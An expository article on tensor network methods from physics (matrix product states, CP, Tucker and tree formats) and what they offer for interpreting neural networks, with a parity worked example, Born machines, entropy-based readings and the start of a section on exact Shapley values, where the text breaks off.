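# What tensor network methods from physics offer for understanding neural networks

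## What are tensor networks, and what counts as explaining a neural network?

A tensor network represents a very large array of numbers as many small arrays joined together. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe quantum systems of many particles, where the full array is too large to store. Psychometricians developed related tools independently, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) recounts, and numerical mathematicians later took up both lines of work. Over the past decade or so, researchers have applied these methods to machine learning. Some build models that are themselves tensor networks, while others apply the same algebra to ordinary trained networks to shrink them or find out what they compute.

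A tensor network uses only multiplication and addition, so linear algebra can give exact answers to questions such as how strongly one half of the network depends on the other, or how much error a simplification introduces. Ordinary neural networks allow few exact answers of this kind, which is why tensor networks interest people trying to understand them. It is far less clear how much of this exactness carries over to the neural networks people actually use.

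### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

A tensor, as we use the term here, is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a colour image has three (height, width and colour channel). Mathematicians define tensors more abstractly, as multilinear maps, but Taylor (2024) notes in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that the two definitions coincide once one has chosen a basis. A tensor with $N$ indices that each take $d$ values holds $d^N$ numbers. The difficulty is that this count grows exponentially with $N$. With $d = 2$, 20 indices give about a million numbers, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

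Contraction joins two tensors by summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication, $C_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$, is a familiar example. The same operation works on tensors with more indices. For example, contracting a three-index tensor with a vector, $M_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ijk}v_k$, gives a matrix. If two tensors share no index, we can multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other. For two vectors, this gives the outer product, $Y_{ij}=a_i b_j$.

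Long sums of this kind soon become hard to read, so researchers draw them as diagrams. In the notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, each tensor is a shape and each of its indices is a line, or leg, attached to that shape. Joining two legs means contracting those indices, and any loose legs are the indices of the result. A reader can therefore see at a glance that a drawing of ten tensors with no loose legs represents a single number, which would take longer to work out from the formula. The drawings are also precise enough to translate into code. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) matches them one to one with calls to einsum, the contraction function in the programming library PyTorch.

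The order of contraction never affects the result, but it can change the cost enormously. Taylor's example is a network shaped like a ladder. Contracting along one rail first builds an intermediate tensor with half as many legs as there are tensors in the ladder, at exponential cost, whereas working along rung by rung keeps every intermediate tensor to three legs at most. (Finding the best order for an arbitrary network is itself a hard problem.)

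### Cutting a tensor in two

How small can the small tensors be? The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the answer. It writes any matrix as a weighted sum of outer products,

$$M=\sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i v_i^\dagger ,$$

where the $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the $v_i$ likewise, and the weights $\lambda_i\ge 0$ are the singular values. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. Truncation means keeping the $k$ largest and dropping the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem no other matrix of rank $k$ comes closer to $M$, and the summed squared error is exactly the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

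A tensor with many indices becomes a matrix when its indices are split into two groups, with a row for each combination of values in the first group and a column for each combination in the second. The singular values $\lambda_i$ from the SVD of that matrix show how strongly the two groups depend on each other. If only one is non-zero, the tensor is a product of two parts. Many singular values of similar size mean strong dependence. Physicists summarize them in one number, the entanglement entropy $S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i=\lambda_i^2$ and the tensor is rescaled so that the $p_i$ add up to one. The entropy is zero for a product and is at most the logarithm of the matrix's rank.

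Making one such cut after another along a row of indices turns the tensor into a chain. This is the matrix product state (MPS), which mathematicians call a tensor train:

$$T_{s_1s_2\cdots s_N}=A^{[1]}_{s_1}A^{[2]}_{s_2}\cdots A^{[N]}_{s_N}.$$

Each position in the chain has one matrix for each value of its index. Multiplying the matrices that match an entry's indices, in order along the chain, gives that entry of $T$. The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a number. The width $\chi$ of the matrices, called the bond dimension, is the number of values that the index shared by two neighbours can take. The chain holds about $Nd\chi^2$ numbers, a count that grows only linearly with $N$.

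How much an MPS compresses a tensor then depends on $\chi$. Any tensor has an exact MPS if the bond dimensions can be large enough, up to $d^{N/2}$ in the middle of the chain. Misguich (2026), in *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks*, shows the worst case by converting a random tensor with fourteen two-valued indices. The bond dimensions double from 2 up to 128 and then halve back down to 2, the largest possible at every cut, so the MPS doesn't compress the tensor at all.

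### A worked example: the parity of twenty bits

The parity of a string of bits is even if the string contains an even number of 1s, and odd otherwise. As a tensor it is a table with one entry per string, 1 for even strings and 0 for odd ones. For twenty bits the table has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ entries. It looks like a poor candidate for compression, since flipping any single bit, anywhere in the string, changes the answer. Yet an MPS of bond dimension 2 reproduces it exactly. The matrices are the same at every position, an identity for each 0 and a swap for each 1:

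$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The calculation starts from the row $(1,0)$, which stands for "even so far"; $(0,1)$ stands for "odd so far". For the string 1011, the first 1 swaps the row to $(0,1)$, the 0 leaves it alone, the next 1 swaps it back to $(1,0)$ and the last 1 gives $(0,1)$. Multiplying by the column $(1,0)^\top$ picks out the first component, which is 0 because 1011 has an odd number of 1s. Absorbing the starting row into the first position and the final column into the last leaves the twenty-bit chain with eighteen inner positions of eight numbers each and two ends of four each, or 152 numbers in all.

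The SVD shows why two is enough. Splitting the string in the middle gives a matrix with 1,024 rows, one for each setting of the first ten bits, and 1,024 columns, one for each setting of the last ten. It has only two distinct rows, because only the parity of the first ten bits matters. Its rank is therefore 2, its two non-zero singular values are both 512, and its entanglement entropy is $\log 2$, or one bit. Truncating to a single term would cause a large error. It could, for instance, keep the strings whose halves are both even and lose those whose halves are both odd, which make up half of all the even strings.

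A small change to the matrices gives a different function. Misguich's notes include a quantum state that amounts to a table of the strings with exactly one 1. The matrix for a 1 moves the row from "none yet" to "one seen" but has no transition out of "one seen", so a second 1 produces zero. In both examples, a person can read the algorithm off the matrices because each value of the bond index has a plain meaning.

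Training can also find such matrices, at least approximately. In *Probabilistic Modeling with Matrix Product States*, Stokes and Terilla (2019) trained chains whose squared entries served as probabilities, using a random 2% of the even twenty-bit strings, or roughly 10,500 of them. The result came close to the uniform distribution over all the even strings, including those not in the training data. The best bond dimension was 3, one more than the exact solution needs; larger bonds led to overfitting. In *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019) used a related training procedure and worked out what it does at each position. Two angles describe each learned tensor. When both are 45 degrees, the tensor is the identity-and-swap pair, up to scale, and any departure from 45 degrees is the error added at that step. They used the statistics of these angles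 to predict how well the model would generalise from a given fraction of the data, and experiments on sixteen-bit strings agreed well with the predictions.

### Gauge freedom

Many other sets of small tensors give the same parity table. We can insert an invertible matrix $X$ and its inverse $X^{-1}$ between any two neighbouring matrices, then multiply $X$ into the left one and $X^{-1}$ into the right one. This changes the small tensors but not their product. Physicists call this gauge freedom, and anyone trying to interpret the small tensors has to account for it.

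In the parity chain, take $X=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ at every bond. The identity stays as it was, but the swap turns into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the two values of the bond index never mix. The component for one value is multiplied by 1 at every position, and the component for the other is multiplied by $-1$ at each 1 in the string, so the entry is $\tfrac12\left(1+(-1)^k\right)$, where $k$ is the number of 1s. The new matrices compute a product of signs instead of a running tally, but both sets of matrices give the correct value for all 1,048,576 entries.

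Canonical forms remove most of this freedom by convention. Starting at one end, we split each small tensor into a part whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors and a remainder, keep the first part in place and multiply the remainder into the next tensor. Doing this from both ends gathers the remainders in one tensor, the orthogonality centre. The SVD of this tensor gives the singular values of the entire large tensor across the neighbouring cut. Truncating there is optimal for the whole chain as well as locally. *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks* (Stoudenmire and Schwab, 2016) uses this to let each bond grow or shrink during training. Misguich adds that every network without loops has such a canonical form, but that the construction fails when there are loops.

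Even a canonical form is not always unique. When two singular values are equal, rotating their vectors among themselves gives another canonical form. Parity's two singular values are both 512, so the running tally and the product of signs both meet the conditions, up to scale.

### Other formats

The sign version of parity belongs to another format, the CP decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of outer products of vectors:

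$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\, a^{(1)}_r\circ a^{(2)}_r\circ\cdots\circ a^{(N)}_r .$$

Parity needs only $R=2$ terms. One is the outer product of twenty copies of $(1,1)$ and the other of twenty copies of $(1,-1)$, each with weight $\tfrac12$. CP is attractive largely because the decomposition is often unique, apart from the order and scaling of the terms. Tarasov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, due to Kruskal. Each index has $R$ vectors, and we let $k$ be the largest number such that every $k of them are linearly independent. If the values of $k$ for all the indices add up to at least $2R+N-1$, the decomposition is unique. For parity they add up to 40 and the threshold is 23, so there is no other two-term decomposition. However, finding the smallest workable $R$ is computationally hard in general, and a best approximation with a given $R$ may not exist.

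The Tucker format keeps one core tensor $G$ with $r$ values per index and attaches a matrix $U^{(n)}$ to each index to translate between the $r$ values and the original $d$:

$$T_{s_1\cdots s_N}=\sum_{\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_N} G_{\alpha_1\cdots\alpha_N}\,U^{(1)}_{s_1\alpha_1}\cdots U^{(N)}_{s_N\alpha_N}.$$

The Tucker decomposition works well for tensors with a few long indices, but becomes impractical with many because the size of its core grows exponentially with the number of indices (*Low-rank tensor methods for model order reduction*, 2015).

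Tree networks, or hierarchical Tucker, avoid the large core by merging indices in stages. A matrix at each leaf turns an original index into one with $r$ values. At each branching point, a three-index tensor $B$ combines the vectors $x$ and $y$ from the two children into a vector $z$, with $z_\gamma=\sum_{\alpha\beta}B_{\alpha\beta\gamma}\,x_\alpha y_\beta$. *A literature survey of low-rank tensor approximation techniques* (2013) gives the storage as order $Ndr+Nr^3$. In a tree that computes parity, each branching point combines the parities of its two branches into one.

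| Format | Numbers stored, roughly | Exact table for 20-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | $d^N$ | 1,048,576 |
| CP with $R$ terms | $NdR$ | 80 |
| MPS with bond dimension $\chi$ | $Nd\chi^2$ | 152 |
| Binary tree with rank $r$ | $Ndr+Nr^3$ | 228 |
| Tucker with rank $r$ | $Ndr+r^N$ | 1,048,656 |

Parity makes most of these formats look better than they usually would, because it treats all bits alike. For other functions, the order of the bits usually matters. For example, suppose a table is 1 when the last ten bits of a string repeat the first ten, and 0 otherwise. The middle bond of an MPS for this table needs dimension 1,024 if the bits are in their natural order, but 2 is enough if each bit is next to its copy. Layout also matters for trees. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) treats the choice of tree as the defining decision in that format and a mismatched tree as its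 main risk.

### Why physicists needed them

The state of $N$ quantum particles with two levels each is a tensor with $2^N$ entries, so storing them all becomes infeasible at a few dozen particles. But most possible states never arise in nature, where particles mostly interact with their neighbours. The lowest-energy states of such systems tend to obey an area law, meaning that the entanglement entropy between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary and not with its volume. *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks* (2013) describes the states that obey this law as an exponentially small corner of the space of all states. In a one-dimensional chain, a region in the middle has a boundary of two points, however long the region is. According to *Tensor Networks for Materials Simulation and Quantum Chemistry* (2026), if there is also an energy gap above the lowest state,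 the entropy across a cut stays bounded at any chain length and a matrix product state (MPS) approximates the lowest state efficiently.

Physicists use bond dimensions from about ten to ten thousand or more. The methods struggle with highly entangled states, long time evolution and many tensor networks in two or more dimensions. The guarantee is hard to carry over to neural networks because it comes from the locality of physical interactions, which has no obvious counterpart in a trained network.

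### Neural networks, and where the algebra stops

A neural network passes a vector through a series of layers. A standard layer computes $y=\sigma(Wx+b)$. It multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant vector $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each component separately. ReLU, a common and simple choice of activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. The components are called neurons, and the values they take while the network runs are its activations.

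Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains one vector per token. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. They multiply each token's vector by matrices to compute a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values, $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from applying the softmax function to the scores $q_i\cdot k_j$, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials over all $j$. Standard layers sit between the attention layers.

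Without activation functions, a stack of standard layers would collapse into one, since $W_2(W_1x)=(W_2W_1)x$ is a single contraction. ReLU prevents this, and it can't be written as a contraction of a fixed weight tensor with copies of the input. Such a contraction always gives a polynomial in the input. ReLU is zero for every negative number but not for positive ones, whereas a polynomial that is zero on a whole interval is zero everywhere. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, a ReLU network acts as one matrix (plus a constant), and $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. Softmax, which uses exponentials and division, isn't a polynomial either.

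We can still tabulate a network as a tensor by running it on every possible input. This takes about a million runs for twenty bits of input, but it is infeasible for a language model. Activation functions prevent us from deriving an exact description directly from the weights. We can approximate them with polynomials, or instead use bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input. The network is then a polynomial model, meaning that its output is a polynomial in the input, and a single weight tensor, possibly a huge one, determines the whole function.

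### What counts as an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a network has learned. Much of this work is activation-based, meaning that researchers run the network on many inputs, record its activations and look for patterns. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to approximate an activation vector $a$ as a combination of items $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary, $a\approx\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$, with nearly all of the strengths $f_i(a)$ at zero. An item together with its strength is called a latent. Researchers label a latent, for example as "French", by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

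Conclusions of this kind depend on which inputs somebody tried. If only one rare phrase triggers a behaviour, activations recorded without that phrase will show no sign of it. Weight-based analysis examines the parameters without running the network on data. The parity chain is the ideal case, since anyone who sees that its matrices are an identity and a swap knows the answer for strings of any length. But weights also determine how a network responds to inputs that will never occur, and this can obscure the structure that matters on real data.

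A description of a network has behavioural faithfulness if it matches the network's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if it also matches the internal steps that produce them. Suppose an ordinary network trained on parity makes no mistakes. The running tally and the product of signs are then both behaviourally faithful descriptions of it, and testing it on more strings cannot show which method, if either, it uses. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal steps.

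A description is auditable if a third party can feasibly check it without trusting whoever produced it. Suppose a developer hands over 152 numbers in a scrambled gauge and says that they compute parity. An auditor can check this by contracting the developer's chain with itself, the known parity chain with itself, and the two chains with each other. Each contraction takes on the order of $Nd\chi^3$ multiplications, here a few hundred. Together, the three results give the summed squared difference between the two tables over all 1,048,576 entries, which is zero exactly when the developer is right. Comparing the 152 numbers one by one with the identity and the swap would wrongly suggest a mismatch, because the gauge is scrambled. The label "French" on an SAE latent allows no comparable check, since an auditor can only sample more texts and see whether the label still fits.

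## What can be read from a model that is itself a tensor network?

We knew in advance which function the parity chain should compute. Researchers have also trained MPS and tree networks on images, film reviews, electricity demand and particle collisions, where nobody knows the right matrices beforehand. Exact calculations on these models have mostly produced probabilities and entropies. Describing the algorithm they learned, as we did with the running tally for parity, has been much harder.

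### From pixels to a chain

The indices of an MPS take discrete values, whereas a pixel has a continuous grey level. Stoudenmire and Schwab bridged the gap by turning each pixel value $x_j$, from 0 for white to 1 for black, into a vector of length one:

$$\phi(x_j)=\left(\cos\tfrac{\pi x_j}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\pi x_j}{2}\right).$$

White becomes $(1,0)$, black becomes $(0,1)$ and greys lie in between. The image becomes the outer product of its pixel vectors, $\Phi(x)=\phi(x_1)\circ\cdots\circ\phi(x_N)$. Writing $c$ and $s$ for the cosine and sine, a two-pixel image has entries $c_1c_2$, $c_1s_2$, $s_1c_2$ and $s_1s_2$. Each entry is a product of one component from each pixel, so a function that is linear in $\Phi$ can still depend on any combination of pixels.

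The classifier is such a function. Each label $\ell$ has a weight tensor $W^\ell$ and a score

$$f^\ell(x)=\sum_{s_1,\ldots,s_N}W^\ell_{s_1\cdots s_N}\,\phi_{s_1}(x_1)\cdots\phi_{s_N}(x_N),$$

and the predicted label is the one whose score is largest in absolute value. For a purely black-and-white image all but one of the products vanish, and the score is a single entry of $W^\ell$. The weight tensor is therefore a lookup table, just like the parity table, and the cosines and sines interpolate between its entries for grey images.

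For ten digits and images of 14 by 14 pixels, this table has $10\times2^{196}$ entries, or about $10^{60}$. Stoudenmire and Schwab stored it as an MPS, with the label as an extra index on one of the small tensors. To score an image, one contracts each pixel vector with its own tensor and multiplies the resulting matrices along the chain. At bond dimension 120, the largest they tried, the tensors have fewer than six million entries in total.

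### Training by sweeps

The training procedure is an adaptation of the density matrix renormalization group, an algorithm that physicists use to find the lowest-energy states of quantum chains. It changes two neighbouring tensors at a time:

1. Contract the two tensors into one. One of them carries the label index.
2. Contract every training image with all the other tensors, which stay fixed for now. This shrinks each image to a small array, and the scores are linear in the merged tensor.
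3. Move the merged tensor a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. The target score is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest.
4. Split the merged tensor in two again with an SVD, drop the small singular values, and hand the label index to the tensor that belongs to the next pair.
5. Repeat with the next pair until the end of the chain, then come back.

The computation required grows linearly with the number of pixels and of training images, but with the cube of the bond dimension. Stoudenmire and Schwab used all the training images at each step. They also tried random batches, the usual practice with neural networks, but couldn't reach the same accuracy.

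They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after halving the resolution and laying the pixels out in a zigzag. The test error was about 5% at bond dimension 10 and 2% at 20. At 120, three sweeps brought it down to 0.97% of the 10,000 test images. MNIST was an easy benchmark even in 2016, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It showed that an algorithm from physics could train a model without activation functions to do a recognisable machine learning task.

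Stoudenmire and Schwab also proposed a way to read the trained chain. In canonical form, the tensors to the left of the orthogonality centre reduce their part of the image to at most 120 numbers, those on the right do the same, and the centre computes the scores from products of the two sets. They compare these numbers to the features in the hidden layer of a neural network. The comparison is exact in this limited sense, but a feature of half the image is a table with $2^{98}$ entries. Stoudenmire and Schwab didn't try to identify what pattern of ink each feature responds to, and it can't be inferred from the features being perpendicular to one another.

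### Exact probabilities

A classifier only has to separate labels. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, trained chains to model the data themselves. They took the probability of a string of bits $v$ to be the square of its entry in the tensor,

$$P(v)=\frac{\Psi(v)^2}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{v}\Psi(v)^2 .$$

This is the Born rule of quantum mechanics, and models of this kind go by the name of Born machines. Squaring keeps the probabilities from being negative. The difficulty would normally lie in $Z$, which is a sum over all $2^N$ strings. A chain makes the sum easy because each bit affects only the matrix at its own position. We can sum over the first bit, then the second, and so on, storing the result so far in a $\chi\times\chi$ matrix:

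$$L_k=\sum_{s}A_s^{[k]\top}L_{k-1}A_s^{[k]} .$$

In the parity chain, for example, the starting row $(1,0)$ gives $L_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. At the first bit, the identity leaves this matrix unchanged and the swap moves the 1 to the opposite corner, so their sum $L_1$ is the identity matrix. Each later bit doubles the matrix. After twenty bits, the top left entry is $2^{19}=524{,}288$, which is the number of even strings.

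To compute a marginal probability, we keep only the term for the known value at each fixed bit. For example, fixing the third bit to 1 removes one doubling, so the total is $2^{18}$, and dividing by $2^{19}$ gives a probability of one half. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such totals. If the first nineteen bits contain an odd number of 1s, the total is 1 when the last bit is 1 and 0 when the last bit is 0, so the last bit must be 1. Each total takes a single pass along the chain.

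Han and colleagues sample from the model by drawing the bit at one end from its marginal distribution, fixing it, drawing its neighbour from the conditional distribution, and continuing to the other end. The samples are independent and follow the model's distribution exactly. Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative model, need a long random walk that can get stuck. Language models that produce one token after another also sample without a random walk, but they condition only on earlier tokens. With an MPS, one can fix any subset of the inputs, such as both ends of a string, and sample the rest.

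The exactness applies to the model's own distribution, which may match the data poorly. On a toy set of thirty 4-by-4 images of bars or stripes, the match was nearly perfect. All of a million samples were among the thirty, out of 65,536 possible images, and the bond dimensions were the smallest that an exact solution allows. On 1,000 MNIST digits at full resolution, bond dimensions of up to 800 were not enough for a close match. The samples had blank margins and plausible pen strokes, but many weren't recognisable as digits. The same chain did much better at restoring missing columns in images, including ones it had not trained on.

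Exact probabilities also made overfitting easy to see. With 1,000 training images at the lower resolution, the average negative log-probability of the test images fell to about 40, then rose quickly with further training. With 60,000 images, it was still falling when training stopped.

Han and colleagues mapped the bond dimensions over the image. The dimensions were large in the middle, where the digits vary, and small along the top and bottom. They were also large at the left and right edges, where the pixels are always white, because the chain ran through the image row by row and any dependence between one row and the next had to pass through those edges. A large bond dimension therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pixels next to it are important.

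### What the entropies show

Entanglement entropy is the quantity that people most often read from these models. It has one clear advantage over the entries of the small tensors, which is that a change of gauge leaves it alone. In a Born machine, however, it isn't a function of the probabilities. Consider two bits with the table

$$\Psi=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four squared entries are $\tfrac14$, so the bits are independent fair coins. But the table's two singular values are equal, so the entropy is one bit, the maximum. Removing the minus sign reduces the entropy to zero without changing any probability. Han and colleagues point out that training can produce such signs and so raise the entanglement for no benefit. A high entropy may therefore reflect only signs, although a low one does guarantee that the two sides are nearly independent.

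Tangpanitanon, Mangkang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States*, avoided squared probabilities and used entropy to study a classifier of film reviews. Their model is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a hidden vector $h$ at each step. In place of an activation function it multiplies two vectors element by element,

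$$h_t=(W^Hh_{t-1})\odot(W^I\phi(w_t)),$$

where $\phi(w_t)$ is the vector that represents word $t$. The update is linear in $h_{t-1}$ and in the word vector, so it is a contraction with a three-index tensor, the same one for every word. Up to the final step that turns the result into a probability, the network is an MPS whose bond dimension is the length of $h$ (plus one, if the layers also add constants). They cut the chain in the middle of each 50-word review and took the entropy as a measure of how much the first half can influence what the network does with the second.

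They first kept the word vectors fixed. As the bond dimension grew from 1 to about 20, the entropy rose and test accuracy increased from 84.7% to 86.3%. Both then levelled off. They give the entropy at the plateau as 2.53 bits in one passage and 1.17 in another, both well below the maximum of 4.32 for that bond dimension. They conclude that a bond dimension of 20 gives the smallest adequate model, and that being able to find it this way is a form of explainability that standard recurrent networks lack.

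When they trained the word vectors along with the rest, the entropy peaked at a bond dimension of about 5 and then fell by a fifth, while test accuracy rose slightly from 90% to 90.5%. The vectors for opposite words such as "boring" and "interesting" also moved apart. Most of the improvement came from the word vectors, which the entropy doesn't measure.

On their second dataset, of shorter reviews, the entropy again rose with the bond dimension. Training accuracy rose from 82.2% to 99.3%, but test accuracy fell from 71.8% to 69.1%. The added entropy came from memorising the training reviews, so entropy alone cannot be used to tell memorisation from useful learning.

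The most concrete example comes from time series. In *Using matrix-product states for time-series machine learning*, Moore, Stackhouse and colleagues (2025) introduced MPSTime, a Born machine with one tensor for each moment in a series. It encodes each measurement as a short vector of polynomial values and is trained in sweeps over the tensors. One of their datasets records the hourly electricity demand of a small Italian city. For real days, they fixed the hourly values one by one, from first to last. After each step, they computed the entropy between each remaining hour and the rest to measure how strongly that hour still depended on the others.

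Averaged over 1,029 test days, fixing hours 1, 2, 8 and 18 reduced the entropy most. Sampling from the model supported this, since the simulated curves for the rest of the day drew closer together as more hours became known. The result is specific enough to test on new data, but it depends on the order in which the hours are fixed. The drop at hour 8 is what that hour adds once the first seven are known, and working backwards from midnight might identify other hours. The result also describes electricity demand, as the model represents it, more than how the model computes.

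### Anomalies and particle jets

In anomaly detection, a good description of the data may be all the user wants. A generative model can flag a record because it has a low probability, and with an MPS the user can then examine marginal and conditional probabilities to find out why. For instance, a network connection might use a common port and transfer an ordinary amount of data, but that port and that amount might almost never occur together. These probabilities distinguish that case from one in which a single field is unusual on its own.

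Aizpurúa, Palmer and Orús applied an MPS to cybersecurity records in *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2024). According to Moore and colleagues, it detected anomalies about as well as two standard neural generative models, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. Entropies and mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another) then indicated which fields in the records mattered most. *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the method from discrete to real-valued data and from chains to trees, and tests it on three benchmark datasets.

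Felser, Trenti and Montangero (2020), in *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data*, trained a tree tensor network to infer the charge of a b quark from measurements of the jet of particles the quark produces after a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. They used what the network had learned to select the important measurements, and adapted the shape of the tree accordingly. They could also trade precision for speed without retraining the network, which matters for detectors that must decide quickly what to record.

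A ranking of inputs like this one is easier to check than most explanations, because one can remove the lowest-ranked measurements and see whether accuracy drops. Even if accuracy holds, the test would not show how the tree combines the remaining measurements.

### Has anyone read a mechanism?

Bradley and colleagues could compare each learned tensor in their parity experiments with a small, known solution. Moore and colleagues' model of electricity demand has bonds of dimension up to 80 and encodes each hour as 12 numbers, so a single tensor in the middle of the chain can hold 76,800 entries. These entries all change with the gauge, and nobody has given them a plain meaning.

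Another of their experiments suggests that there may be no simple rule to find. They trained MPSTime on 1,000 noisy sine curves with a steady upward trend and only eight phases, or starting points in the cycle. They then tested it on curves with 5,000 phases spread over the whole cycle, hiding half of each curve for the model to fill in. The error was as low as the noise allowed near the eight training phases and rose between them, peaking at the midpoints. Copying the missing half from the most similar training curve gave the same pattern of peaks, with generally larger errors.

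So the chain had learned eight families of curves, with the noise averaged out, rather than the rule that generates a sine curve from any phase. Probabilities computed from the chain would be exact but would not describe that rule. Moore and colleagues suggest using the same tensor at every time point, which would build in the fact that a shifted sine curve is still a sine curve. The parity chain also uses the same tensor at every position, which is a large part of why it is so easy to understand.

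A recent alternative keeps only the first step of the model in tensor form. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tensor Neural Network for Interpretable and Predictive Representations*, published in November, treat inputs that are arrays, such as images or tables of user behaviour. The model multiplies the array $X$ entry by entry with a learned pattern $B_k$ of the same shape and adds up the results to give one number. It does this for $K$ patterns and passes the $K$ numbers to an ordinary ReLU network $g$:

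$$g\big(\langle X,B_1\rangle,\ldots,\langle X,B_K\rangle\big).$$

Each pattern is a CP decomposition with few terms. For a 100-by-100 array, a pattern with three terms has 603 parameters instead of 10,000. Training also penalises whole patterns and the rows or columns within them, so unnecessary ones drop to zero. Chen and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the amount of data needed depends mainly on the smallest number of patterns that suffices and only weakly on the size of the array.

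The patterns have the same shape as the input, so they can be inspected directly. On photographs of faces, the patterns for recognising a smile covered the mouth, cheeks and eyes, while those for a closed mouth covered only the mouth. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations in which they planted the relevant regions themselves, and the learned patterns closely matched those regions. Few explainability studies in this area include a check against a known answer.

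This reading has two limits. The patterns show which parts of the input the model uses, but the ReLU network that turns the $K$ numbers into a prediction is as opaque as any other. The patterns also aren't unique, because one can mix them and have the first layer of $g$ undo the mixing, much like a change of gauge. Chen and colleagues call the model highly non-identifiable. The penalties favour sparse patterns, which narrows the choice but doesn't always leave only one.

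### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues report clear improvements over convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images, on four real datasets. This is the newest comparison, but their model gets its flexibility from an ordinary neural network, so we can learn little from it about pure tensor networks.

The most careful recent comparison on time series is by Moore and colleagues, who repeated each classification test on 30 different splits of the data. Their tensor network model, MPSTime, was competitive on heartbeat recordings and electricity demand with InceptionTime, a deep neural network, and HIVE-COTE 2.0, a large ensemble of classifiers. On the brightness of stars, its accuracy was 88.7%, against 91.3% for InceptionTime and 95.9% for HIVE-COTE. MPSTime did better at filling in missing values. On the heartbeat and electricity data, it had lower errors than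 two neural networks at nearly every amount of missing data, although for one class of star a matrix method beat it over most of the range. All of these series had 100 points or fewer, and the electricity model had only 67 days of training data.

*Quantum computing for data analysis in high energy physics* (2022), a review, describes Felser and colleagues' tree as performing about as well as a deep neural network on simulated jets. The film-review model's 90.5% put it 21st of 35 on a public ranking where the leader had 97.2%. Tensor networks can thus keep up with ordinary neural networks on small problems with short inputs. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* and found hardly any evidence either way on large modern benchmarks. Much of the work they cover still uses MNIST or its successor Fashion-MNIST,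 a set of small pictures of clothing.

### No agreed measure of interpretability

Valverde and colleagues count interpretability among the main strengths of tensor network models, but they criticize the field for having no standard metrics or protocols for judging how interpretable a model is. The studies above support this criticism. One gives the smallest adequate bond dimension as its explanation, another a list of informative hours, and a third a picture of a face with the mouth highlighted. These explanations share no common scale for comparing them with each other or with explanations of ordinary networks. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, could provide one, and Valverde and colleagues note that these values can be computed exactly for tensor networks.

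The review also lists privacy as a strength, which is in tension with its claim about interpretability. An owner can use gauge freedom to scramble the parameters and so hide traces of the training data. Valverde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the internal structure harder to reverse-engineer, but hold that interpretability can survive or even improve. Both can be true if interpretability means reading probabilities and entropies, which are the same in every gauge. Someone looking for an algorithm in the matrices would first have to undo the scrambling.

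## Can explanations of tensor-network models be computed exactly?

Shapley values, which could serve as a common scale for comparing explanations, can be computed exactly in polynomial time for a matrix product state (MPS). The same method extends to decision trees and some very narrow neural networks, but for most neural networks people can only estimate the values. Even exact values describe how a model behaves and reveal little about how it works inside.

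### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the method is called SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the model's output.

The method needs a value $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the inputs. The usual choice, called interventional, keeps the inputs in $S$ as they are in the example $x$ that we want to explain. It draws the other inputs from a distribution $P$ and averages the output:

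$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

Now add the inputs to an empty coalition one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment when $i$ joins. With $N$ inputs, this comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

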